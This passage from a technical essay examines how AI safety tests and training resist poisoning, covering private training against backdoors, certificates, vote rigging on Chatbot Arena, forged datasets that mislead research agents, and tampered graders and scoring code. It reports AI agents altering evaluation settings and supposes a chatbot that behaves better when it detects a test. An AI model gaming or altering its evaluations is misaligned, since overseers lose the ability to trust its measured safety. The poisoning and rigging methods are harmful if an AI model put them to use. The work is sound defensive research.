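A newer design, *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026), combines random numbers from the user and the server. The user commits to an answer and a random number before the server reveals its own number, so neither can control the result. *VDDP* (2025) also checks the work of servers that add noise on behalf of many clients. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) goes further by having a trusted part of each client's system sign the original data, which also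 makes lying harder.

Cheu and colleagues also recommend secure multiparty computation, in which participants jointly compute a result without revealing their data to one another. This lets them add noise once, as a trusted party would. If the protocol also checks that every input is a valid answer, a dishonest user has no more influence than under central privacy.

Statistical detection is easier to deploy but less dependable. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for unusual patterns among reports. Against a leading attack, its method for finding fake users usually has an F1 score of about 0.8, compared with 0.3 for an earlier method. F1 combines the share of fakes found with the share of flagged users who are fake, and 1 is perfect. When attackers disguise individual reports, a separate check detects that an attack is happening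 in almost all the settings tested. But detection can't identify users who lie about their data and then follow the protocol. In yes-or-no randomised response, a single forged report also looks exactly like an honest one.

### Pooled safety data

When users' reports are randomised individually, stronger privacy lets an attacker manipulate a safety test by changing fewer of them. Suppose a chatbot must give harmful replies to fewer than 5 percent of users. Without randomisation, an attacker must change 5 percent of the answers to make a chatbot at that limit look perfectly safe. With randomised response, changing 2.3 percent of the reports is enough at ε = 1, and 0.25 percent is enough at ε = 0.1, where privacy is stronger. These percentages are the same however many users take part. Developers who want strong local privacy should therefore enforce the randomisation and make it hard to create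 fake accounts.

If patients trust hospitals with their raw data, the hospitals should add noise to their totals rather than to each patient's record. Suppose 20 hospitals, each with 5,000 patients, count the harmful outcomes of a diagnostic system that harms 5 percent of patients, and each hospital adds Laplace noise to its count at ε = 0.1. A dishonest hospital can report zero instead of about 250, which lowers the overall rate by 0.25 percentage points. It can't report a number much below zero without arousing suspicion, because honest noise rarely exceeds 50. If patients randomised their own answers at the same ε, 26 dishonest patients could lower the rate by the same amount.

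Pooling gives less protection when companies report on their own systems. The results for hospitals rely on the assumption that honest sources draw data from the same distribution, but rates of harm differ between companies' chatbots. A false report therefore can't be detected by comparing it with other companies' data, and a company can prove that it added its noise correctly without having recorded every incident. An independent auditor needs to collect the test data or check a random sample of the company's raw records.

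## Private training as a defence against poisoned training data

An honest safety test misses a backdoor whose trigger is not among its prompts, so the developer has to prevent the backdoor during training. If the training algorithm is differentially private, the guarantee covers the whole model, so a few altered training records can change the probability of any behaviour, including behaviour on untested prompts, by only a limited factor.

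Suppose a model trained on honest data would comply with a dangerous request containing the trigger with probability 0.1 percent. With ε = 0.1 and 10 poisoned training records, that probability can rise to at most 0.27 percent. The developer does not need to know the trigger, because the same limit, a factor of about 2.7, applies to every prompt. But the guarantee is only relative to a model trained on honest data, so it does not help if that model would also be unsafe.

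### Private gradient descent

Developers usually train neural networks privately with differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch by including each training record independently with a small probability q.
2. For each record in the batch, compute the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the model's error on that record changes with each parameter.
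3. Clip the gradient. If its length is greater than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add normal noise with standard deviation σC to each number in the total.
5. Adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Clipping ensures that adding or removing one record changes the total by at most C, however strange the record is. The noise hides a change of that size, and random sampling helps further because most steps do not use the record.

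Training takes thousands of steps, and each one uses up some privacy. Software called a privacy accountant adds up the loss and reports the overall ε and δ. When σ is much larger than q, each step behaves almost like ordinary Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/q, as *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) observes. After T steps, the training is therefore roughly μ-Gaussian private with

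μ ≈ q√T / σ.

In that paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs, σ is 3 and the average batch has 128 records. Eight passes through the data take about 3,125 steps, which gives a μ of about 0.048. Adding or removing 25 records raises μ to about 1.2. The probability of a behaviour could then be up to about 13 percent, if it was 1 percent under honest training.

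### How far an attacker can lower the expected cost

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, described the attacker's goal as a cost to minimise. The cost might be the distance between the trained model and one the attacker wants, or the model's error in giving the labels the attacker has chosen. Private training is random, so the attacker can only aim for a low average cost J over the training noise. For any cost that is never negative, they proved that

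J(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−rε) × J(honest data).

The minimum possible cost therefore falls exponentially with the number of poisoned records r but never reaches zero. At ε = 0.1, an attacker needs at least 7 records to halve the cost and at least 47 to reduce it a hundredfold.

Under approximate privacy, the bound can reach zero. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001 and a cost on clean data equal to half the maximum, it reaches zero at 86 poisoned records.

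If an attacker wants the model to make more mistakes, r poisoned records can multiply its expected error by at most e^(rε). At ε = 0.1, ten poisoned records can raise an error rate of 5 percent to at most 13.6 percent. The bound is a multiple of the error rate without poisoning, so a more accurate private model also has a better guarantee. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (Vos, Vos and colleagues, 2023) uses this connection. It presents private decision trees that lose less accuracy to noise, then derives limits on the success of backdoor attacks against them.

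Ma and colleagues also built attacks on private learners. Their attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and the noise distribution, but not the actual noise the algorithm will draw. The attacker first uses a heuristic to choose which records to alter. It then repeatedly simulates private training with fresh noise and adjusts those records, within the permitted range of values, to bring the trained model closer to its goal. Once the attacker could alter enough records, the attacks worked on two kinds of private learner, one that adds noise to the training objective and another that adds it to the finished model. But they did less damage than the theorem allows, and Ma and colleagues could not say whether better attacks exist or the bound overstates the possible damage.

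### A certificate for one prediction

A bound on average cost does not guarantee any particular prediction. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, described how to certify that poisoning cannot change a model's answer for one given input:

1. Train many models on the same data, each with fresh noise.
2. Let the models vote on the input's class, and return the class with the most votes.
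3. From the votes, compute a lower confidence limit p₁ on the probability of the winning class and an upper limit p₂ on that of the runner-up.
4. Find the largest r for which group privacy rules out a change of winner.

With ε-privacy, r altered records can lower the winner's probability to no less than e^(−rε) × p₁ and raise the runner-up's to no more than e^(rε) × p₂. The winner stays ahead as long as

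r < ln(p₁/p₂) / (2ε).

If p₁ is 90 percent, p₂ is 5 percent and ε is 0.1, this certifies the prediction against 14 altered records. Privacy also limits how fast the 10 percent probability of not choosing the winner can grow, and using that limit raises the figure to 18. The certificate covers only one record at ε = 1 and none at ε = 2.

Training many models for this vote does not weaken its guarantee, unlike rerunning a private safety test until it passes. The vote only estimates the probabilities for a single training run, and these are fixed once the data are fixed. The developer can compute the certificate from data that may already be poisoned. If changing up to r records cannot alter the prediction, undoing an attacker's changes to up to r records cannot alter it either.

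The number of models limits how strong a guarantee a vote can give. Even if 1,000 models all agree, the winning label's probability is known, with 99.9 percent confidence, only to be at least 99.3 percent. With the CIFAR-10 settings above, that certifies a prediction against about 50 added or removed records. The certificate applies only to the vote, so a developer who deploys just one of the models has only the weaker guarantee about probabilities.

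### A theorem that needed correcting

Researchers summarise these certificates as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the prediction is correct and provably unaffected by r altered records. Liu and colleagues trained 1,000 models each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and 500 for CIFAR-10 on subsets of 10,000 images. On Fashion-MNIST they reported a certified accuracy of 52.21 percent at r = 80, while the other methods they tested reached at most 27.23 percent.

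The 52.21 percent figure is unproved because the theorem behind it contains a mistake. The theorem accounts for the higher chance that at least one of r altered records lands in a batch, but it assumes that these records together can move the total gradient by only one clipping length. If every step used the whole dataset, the theorem would give the same privacy guarantee for 80 altered records as for one. But 80 forged records that all push in the same direction would move the total by 80 clipping lengths, about 27 times the standard deviation of the noise at σ = 3.

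*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* points out the mistake and gives a corrected formula, which allows for a change of r clipping lengths. This formula is safe but pessimistic. If an attacker alters 80 of the 60,000 Fashion-MNIST training images, a batch of 128 contains 0.17 of them on average, and rarely more than one. The paper therefore also gives a tighter method, which uses the exact distribution of the number of altered records in each batch. It analyses every combination of additions and removals separately, then combines the steps numerically. For additions and removals, no better certificate is possible without knowing more about the particular model and data.

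### Policies learned from recorded episodes

The attacks on off-policy evaluation described earlier distort the estimated value of a fixed policy. In offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns a policy from recorded episodes, poisoned records can also change the policy itself. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) applied private training to this problem in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They considered attackers who corrupt whole trajectories during data collection and attackers who alter single steps afterwards.

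Their method gives two kinds of certificate. One shows that the policy will choose the same action in a given situation, using a vote among 50 privately trained policies. The other sets a lower limit on the expected total reward. If b is the largest possible reward, J is the expected reward without poisoning, and ε and δ are the privacy parameters for a group of r records, then the expected reward after poisoning is at least

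e^(−ε) × (J − bδ).

The table shows their results for two Atari games with one learning algorithm. COPA is an earlier method that divides the data into parts and trains a policy on each.

| Game | Training | Average reward | Altered trajectories withstood by an average action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | ordinary | 20.1 | no certificate |
| Freeway | private, σ = 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | private, σ = 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
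| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Breakout | ordinary | 385.4 | no certificate |
| Breakout | private, σ = 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | private, σ = 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |

Liu and colleagues also report that the expected reward falls by less than half if an attacker poisons 7.17 percent of the trajectories in Freeway (about 70 of 976) or 2.05 percent in Breakout (about 75 of 3,648).

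The trajectory figures may need the same correction as the 2023 results, because the 2025 paper relies on the earlier one for its guarantee and does not derive how privacy weakens as more trajectories are altered. A rough calculation for Freeway also casts doubt on the figures. If each training step draws 32 trajectories, as the stated batch size suggests, an average batch contains more than three of the 102 altered trajectories. With σ = 3, these can shift the total by about 1.1 standard deviations of the noise. After a single training step, that is enough to overturn a unanimous vote of 50 policies, which establishes a probability of only about 85 percent. The calculation does not apply if the batch size counts individual game steps instead.

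### Backdoors that alter both training and test inputs

A certificate for poisoned training data compares two models on the same input, but a backdoor attacker also alters the input by adding a trigger. A developer who knew the trigger could add it to an input and certify the result directly, though normally only the attacker knows it. Backdoor certificates avoid the need to know the trigger by comparing the poisoned model's answer on the altered input with the answer of a model trained on clean data on the original input.

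*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* obtains such a certificate by adding noise to each test image as well as to the training gradients. If both kinds of noise are roughly Gaussian, their effects combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

total shift = √( (rμ)² + (t/s)² ),

where t is the size of the trigger, measured as the length of the change across all pixels, and s is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel. In a choice between two classes, a prediction with a 90 percent probability survives as long as the total shift is below 1.28. With μ = 0.048, that allows about 26 added or removed training records if the test image is unchanged, 24 if the trigger is half as large as s, and 16 if it is as large as s.

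The paper's numerical method also handles combinations that have no simple formula. The paper derives an explicit formula for a version that replaces private training with partitioning. In this version, the developer divides the training data into N parts and trains a model on each, so r altered records can affect at most r of the N votes. The formula combines this limit with the noise on the test image.

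The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 and started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The certificates treat that network as fixed, so they cover poisoning of MNIST or CIFAR-10 but not of ImageNet. Similarly, when a developer privately fine-tunes a public language model, a certificate of this kind covers poisoning of the fine-tuning data but not of the data the public model was trained on.

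Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, certify models against backdoor attacks without private gradient descent. They train each model on a small random sample of the data, called a bag, after adding noise to the images and sometimes to the labels. At test time, they add noise to the image and take a vote among the models. Their certificates can cover attacks with limits on how many training images the attacker alters, how much each one changes, whether labels change, and how large the trigger is.

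Small bags help because they contain few poisoned images. The task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s has about 13,000 training images, so poisoning 2 percent of them means altering about 260. If the trigger and each alteration have length 1, a model trained on all the images has to withstand a combined change of length √261, or about 16. A bag of 100 images contains two poisoned ones on average, which reduces the combined change to √3, or about 1.7, so much less noise is needed to hide it.

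On this task, Rose and Oprea's method had a certified accuracy of over 45 percent with 2 percent of the training images poisoned. An earlier method, which adds noise to the whole training set, could not certify a useful accuracy with more than 0.5 percent poisoned. But a classifier that ignored its training data and always answered "1" would be right about half the time, and poisoning could not affect it. Rose and Oprea's method is therefore a mathematical advance over the earlier one, but not yet a useful defence at 2 percent poisoning.

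The advantage of limiting the change to each image also disappears quickly as the limit is loosened. On MNIST, allowing changes of length 2 instead of 1 left the certificate little better than one from bagging alone, which allows the attacker to change images in any way. Label noise helped only in tasks with two classes. The method needed 10,000 trained models for MNIST, and training that many large language models would be infeasible.

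Both 2026 papers tested only image classifiers. The noise that hides small changes to an image would not hide a trigger phrase in a prompt, so certifying language models would require a different kind of noise or a guarantee from training alone.

### What private training does to known attacks

In experiments, private training often stops more poisoning than the proofs guarantee. Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper includes a test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, in which some of the 2,000 trajectories had their rewards replaced. Private training with σ = 2 gave an average reward of 87.0 on clean data.

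| Attack | Trajectories poisoned | Average reward | Reported lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | 10% | 79.7 | 48.8 |
| Random rewards | 20% | 75.9 | 23.2 |
| Rewards with reversed sign | 10% | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| Rewards with reversed sign | 20% | 61.0 | 23.2 |

Neither attack was designed to exploit the weaknesses of private training, so the gap does not show how well the policy would withstand an attack that was.

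Some defences work even when ε is so large that group privacy gives no meaningful guarantee for a single record. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues attribute this to differences between the gradients of poisoned and clean records. In the attacks they studied, the poisoned gradients were much longer and pointed in different directions. Clipping removes the extra length even when there is too little noise for meaningful privacy. They found that private gradient descent made most of the attacks less effective or harder to carry out, although one very strong attack still succeeded.

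Clipping is worth trying, but it does not guarantee protection. An attacker who knows about it can design poisoned records with gradients of ordinary length and add more of them. Each poisoned record then has as much influence as a clean one, and only the noise and the number of poisoned records limit their combined effect.

### Poisoning as a test of privacy claims

The same mathematics lets an auditor use poisoning to check whether software is as private as its developer claims. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea introduced this use in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020). The auditor trains many models on a clean dataset and many on a copy with r poisoned records, then counts how often some chosen behaviour appears, such as a response to a trigger. If the training is ε-private, the two probabilities can differ by at most a factor of e^(rε), so

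ε ≥ ln( probability with poison ÷ probability without ) / r.

For example, suppose the behaviour appears in 300 of 1,000 models trained with one poisoned record and in 10 of 1,000 trained without it. Allowing for chance, the true probabilities are at least 27.2 percent with the record and at most 1.8 percent without it. The auditor can therefore conclude with about 95 percent confidence that ε is at least 2.7. If the developer claimed ε = 1, either the proof or the software is wrong.

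An audit can disprove a claimed ε but cannot confirm it, because a better attack might reveal a larger value. The number of training runs also limits what an audit can show. Even if the behaviour appeared in all 1,000 poisoned models and none of the clean ones, the auditor could conclude only that ε is at least about 5.6.

Auditors should also test groups of records when checking protection against poisoning. The mistake in the 2023 theorem concerned groups, and its formula for a single record was correct, so an audit that poisoned one record at a time would have missed the mistake.

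### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a language model, whatever the model's size. To rule out such an attack through group privacy, a developer would need a guarantee that still gives a meaningful bound for a group of about 250 documents.

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that it had trained privately from scratch. Its stated guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^(−10), and the unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose honest training would produce some harmful behaviour with a probability of one in a million. Group privacy then limits the probability after poisoning as follows:

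| Poisoned sequences | Highest probability the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 16% |
| 7 or more | 100% |

For groups of 13 or more sequences, the δ term alone exceeds 1, so the guarantee gives no protection, even against behaviour that honest training would never produce. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or about 410 sequences. For a group of that size, the multiplying factor is e^820, a number with 357 digits.

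The published guarantee does not rule out that 250 documents could put a backdoor in VaultGemma, although clipping and noise might stop the attack in practice. A detailed analysis of the training run could also give a better bound than the two published numbers do. To limit the factor for 410 sequences to e, about 2.7, the developer would need an ε of about 0.0024, more than 800 times smaller than VaultGemma's, and a negligible δ.

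Larger datasets make such a guarantee easier to achieve if the attacker contributes a fixed number of documents. With the batch size, noise and number of passes through the data held constant, μ is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training records. In the CIFAR-10 settings, 250 altered records give a combined μ of about 12, but with 7 million training records instead of 50,000 it would be about 1. A behaviour that would have a 1 percent probability without the attack could then have a probability of at most about 9 percent.

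Language models do not get this full benefit. Developers who train them privately use very large batches, because averaging over more records reduces the effect of the noise on each step. But larger batches also include each record in a larger share of the steps, which raises μ again. If the noise and the number of passes stay the same, a developer who increases the batch size in proportion to the dataset gains no protection from the extra data.

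## Attacks the guarantee does not cover

Every bound so far assumes that an attacker changes at most r of the n records and leaves the rest of the evaluation alone. This assumption often fails in real evaluations of AI systems. An attacker may control far more than r records, or may change something else, such as the scoring code or the choice of prompts.

### Rankings that a few votes can change

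On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a score θ_i and assumes that

Pr( i beats j ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j))).

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the votes that most affected the rankings. In a set of 57,477 votes, removing two swapped the models in first and second place, and removing three changed the top five. In each of the two votes, a leading model had lost to one ranked below 40th. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that reversing three votes in the same data also changes the leader.

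The most likely explanation is that the top two models were almost tied. The data cover 64 models, so each was in about 1,800 votes on average. With that many votes, the difference between two models' win rates has a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points from chance alone. Changing two votes can shift the difference by only about 0.2 points. A ranking has to put one model first even when the data can't separate the top two, but a safety test can withhold a pass.

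Requiring a clear lead makes rankings harder to manipulate. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also counted the vote changes needed to move a model far enough above the one ranked just ahead of it that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average as simply overtaking it, though in several datasets changing 5 percent of the votes or fewer was still enough.

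### Vote rigging

Deliberate manipulation takes more votes, because an attacker usually adds new votes and can't choose which old ones to delete. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated such attacks on about 1.7 million historical votes. The simulated attacker recognised the target model's replies 95 percent of the time and voted only when that model appeared. The attacker needed 696 votes to lift the second-ranked model to first place, and 3,127 to lift the fifth-ranked one. Chatbot Arena's developers, who worked with the researchers on defences, knew of no real attempt.

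*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can also raise a target model's rank with votes on pairs that don't include it, because every vote affects the scores of the target's rivals. With 20,000 new votes, this raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on pairs that included the target. Filtering out votes that contradicted past win rates reduced the gain, but even the strictest filter left the target six or seven places higher.

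Bounded sensitivity would have helped here, but it would have made the ranking less precise. With 1.7 million votes and 129 models, each model has about 26,000 votes on average. If the site ranked models by win rate, 696 forged votes could change the difference between two closely matched models by about 2.6 percentage points. To call one model better with 95 percent confidence, the site would need a lead of about 0.7 points without an attacker and 3.3 points with one. Guarding against 3,127 forged votes would add nearly 11 points to the required lead, instead of 2.6. Many neighbouring models would then have to share a rank.

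A private ranking costs more. Cai, Chakraborty and Wang (2025), in *Optimal Differentially Private Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that with K models and v votes per model, separating two neighbouring ranks requires a gap in average win rate of about

√( ln K / v ) + ln K / (vε),

and that no private method can do better by more than a constant factor. Setting ε to 1/696 makes the privacy term about 13 percentage points for the 1.7 million votes, compared with 1.4 for the sampling term, ignoring constants. Protecting whole users instead of single votes would raise the cost further.

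Xia and Gu (2026), in *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons*, measured the loss of precision on 99 recent models that had all written a scene based on *Hamlet*. Their test checks whether the data rule a model out of the top ten. With a random 60 percent of the comparisons, the test ruled out DeepSeek-V3.1 in every non-private run that gave finite scores, but in only 44 percent of runs at ε = 1. An ε of 1 protects a single comparison, so guarding against hundreds would require much more data.

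### Poisoned datasets from public repositories

Researchers increasingly let AI agents find their data as well as analyse it. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested what happens when one of the available datasets is forged. They made two poisoned versions of each of their real datasets, which covered five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. One version contradicted a finding that the real data supported, and the other exaggerated it. For example, they added invented later studies to a table of hiring studies that ended in 2021. They gave each forgery a misleading description.

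The team placed the forgeries on four data-sharing platforms, in private repositories that looked public to the agents. They then gave three commercial agents research questions that did not mention any dataset. Each agent ran five times on every combination of topic, prompt wording and poisoned version, with three wordings and two poisoned versions per topic, for 450 runs in total.

The agents retrieved the poisoned data in 84 percent of runs and flagged the manipulation in only 6 percent. In 49.6 percent of runs, the final report fully supported the false conclusion without caveats. This rate ranged from 31 percent for OpenAI's Codex to 62 percent for Google's Gemini CLI. The two opposite falsehoods succeeded about equally often. In some runs, an agent that had found both the real and poisoned versions questioned the methods behind the real one.

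No choice of statistic, clipping limit or noise could have protected these analyses. Some of the forgeries still contained many genuine rows, but the attacker could have changed any row in the file, so r equals n. An attacker with that much control can replace an unsafe system's records with records from a safe one, and the unsafe system then passes as often as the safe one would. A test that limits false passes to 5 percent even under this attack can therefore pass safe systems at most 5 percent of the time.

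Using several independent datasets restores some protection, because the designer can then count poisoned datasets instead of poisoned records. If an analyst takes the median of estimates from five separate sources and two sources are corrupt, the median still lies within the range of the three uncorrupted estimates. This fails if one attacker can supply three of the five sources.

### Attacks on shared components

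An evaluation also depends on components that affect many records at once. In the chatbot audit of 1,000 replies, with its limit of 38, these include the grader, the program that counts harmful replies and the rule for choosing prompts. An attacker who changes any of them can help a chatbot with a true harmful-reply rate of 5 percent pass without editing any record by hand.

One attack is to change the scoring code. If someone edits a line so that the program skips every second harmful reply, the count averages 25 and the chatbot passes more than 99 percent of the time. Differential privacy does not help because the attacker has changed the procedure rather than its data. According to OpenAI, AI agents altered evaluation settings on the company's research computers in July 2026.

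A corrupted automated grader has a similar effect. Xia and Gu used a single language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge every comparison in their study. Nobody tampered with it, but a bias in such a judge would affect every record. If a grader in the chatbot audit misses a quarter of harmful replies, the recorded rate falls from 5 to 3.75 percent, and the chatbot passes about 58 percent of the time. With 10,000 prompts and the matching limit of 463, it passes almost every time. The threshold shift would still work if the designer counted every wrong grade in r, but the number of wrong grades grows with the dataset, from about 12 in the original audit to about 125 in the larger one. A designer who sets r to the number of records an intruder could edit would miss these errors.

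A biased choice of prompts can make an unsafe system pass even if every reply and grade is genuine. Suppose 10 percent of users' prompts concern a risky subject on which the chatbot gives harmful replies 41 percent of the time. If its rate on everything else is 1 percent, its overall rate is 5 percent. If the developer takes only 5 percent of the test prompts from the risky subject, the measured rate falls to 3 percent, and the chatbot passes 94 percent of the time. This is equivalent to replacing about 50 of the 1,000 records. Lowering the limit of 38 by 50 to account for this would make it negative, so no chatbot could pass.

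Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found the same weakness in Chatbot Arena data with over 100,000 votes on 55 models. They added up to 10,000 copies of real contests in the language that most favoured a chosen model. They also added copies of models that the chosen model beats more easily than its rivals do. Ten copies moved one model from 19th place to 4th. Combined with false votes, these methods raised some models by up to 45 places.

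A system can also defeat the test by behaving differently when it detects one. A chatbot might give harmful replies to 10 percent of ordinary users but only 1 percent of test prompts, perhaps because the test prompts share a recognisable format. It would almost always pass, even though no test record was false. A backdoor with a secret trigger causes a related problem.

### Stable tests that measure the wrong thing

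A test can resist poisoning and still measure something other than safety. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests for testing whether language models refuse. Many of the requests contain openly alarming words that real attackers would avoid. When the researchers reworded them without such language but kept the intent, the average share of requests that drew a harmful and usable answer rose sharply across ten models:

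| Collection | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |

The models had apparently learned to refuse requests based more on their wording than on their content. The exact figures depend on an automated judge and on how well the new wording preserved each request, but neither seems likely to explain such a large gap.

A poisoning-resistant test would have missed the problem. AdvBench has 520 requests, so a rate of 3.86 percent is about 20 harmful answers. Suppose a system has to show a rate below 10 percent. At the 5 percent significance level, it can give at most 40 harmful answers, or 30 if the test guards against 10 altered records. A system with 20 harmful answers would pass, even if the test guarded against 20 altered records.

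Golchin and Wetter also found that over 45 percent of the AdvBench requests were nearly identical to another request. The calculation above treats the 520 answers as independent, but a model that refuses one request will probably refuse its near-copies. The answers therefore provide less evidence than 520 independent ones would, and the true false-pass probability may be well above 5 percent even on honest data.

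A stable ranking can also mislead. MT-bench is far more stable than Chatbot Arena, perhaps because it uses 80 carefully written questions and expert graders. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes to change the leader. But MT-bench compares only six models, and its stability doesn't show whether its questions reflect what users need.

### Justifying a value of r

The usual reply to these objections is that statistics should be only one layer of defence. Security measures keep out most false records and give the designer reason to believe that at most r remain. The statistical bound then covers the remaining ones. Using both is sensible because underestimating r can make a false pass almost certain.

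For a public leaderboard, the designer can estimate r from what an attack would cost. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* uses the formula

cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of learning to recognise the target.

Without any defences, the total is about $440. Logins and limits on votes per account raise the first term, and CAPTCHAs raise the second. Rejecting repeated prompts could raise the second term to about $2.20 per action, because the attacker would have to prepare a new prompt each time. Lifting the second-ranked model to first took 45,000 interactions, since the target rarely appeared, so the attack would cost roughly $99,000 at that rate. An attacker with $10,000 could then cast about 70 useful votes. Guarding against 70 votes adds about 0.3 percentage points to the required lead, compared with 2.6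 points for guarding against 696 votes.

This estimate has limits because, as the same paper concedes, a rich attacker could hire many real people to vote. The paper also proposes looking for accounts with unusual voting patterns, but an attacker can hide by following the public ranking in contests that don't involve the target. The site can detect these imitators by publishing a slightly altered ranking, but this misinforms everyone else.

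Provenance checks help with public datasets. Gyevnár and colleagues warned their agents about poisoning and had them audit datasets by looking for citing papers, signs of genuine use, statistical anomalies and conflicts with related data. With the audit, the attacker fully succeeded in none of 150 runs, and the agents flagged the manipulation in 77 percent. When the agents were only told to act as careful scientists, the attacker fully succeeded in 17 percent of runs. Zero successes in 150 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 2 percent, and the agents still used the poisoned data in 40 percent of the audited runs. An attacker who knew about the audit could also avoid the simplest anomalies, such as impossible values.

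Digital signatures protect records after collection. If each grader signs a grade when entering it, nobody else can alter it later without that grader's key. The designer then only has to allow for dishonest graders and stolen keys, and can limit the damage by restricting how many replies each grader grades.

An auditor can also set r by checking a random sample of grades. Suppose the developer freezes the 1,000 graded replies, and independent graders then re-mark 400 of them, chosen at random. If eight or more grades were false, the chance of finding none in the sample would be below 2 percent. The designer can therefore set r to 7 and fail the chatbot if the sample contains any false grade. In the worst case, the chance of missing the false grades adds to the test's own false-pass probability, so the designer first lowers the limit from 38 to 37 to keep the total below 5 percent. Subtracting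 7 then gives a final limit of 30, and a chatbot with a true rate of 3 percent passes about 55 percent of the time. The example assumes that honest graders always agree. If they don't, the auditor has to allow for some disagreement and needs a larger sample.

Re-marking would expose a biased grader if the new graders do not share its bias. It would not expose altered scoring code, but an outsider can detect the alteration by running a separately written program on the raw grades. Someone other than the developer should draw the prompts, using a rule fixed in advance, to prevent a biased choice. A system that recognises tests is harder to deal with because all its test records are genuine. The auditor has to make the test look like ordinary use, or grade a random sample of replies that real users received.
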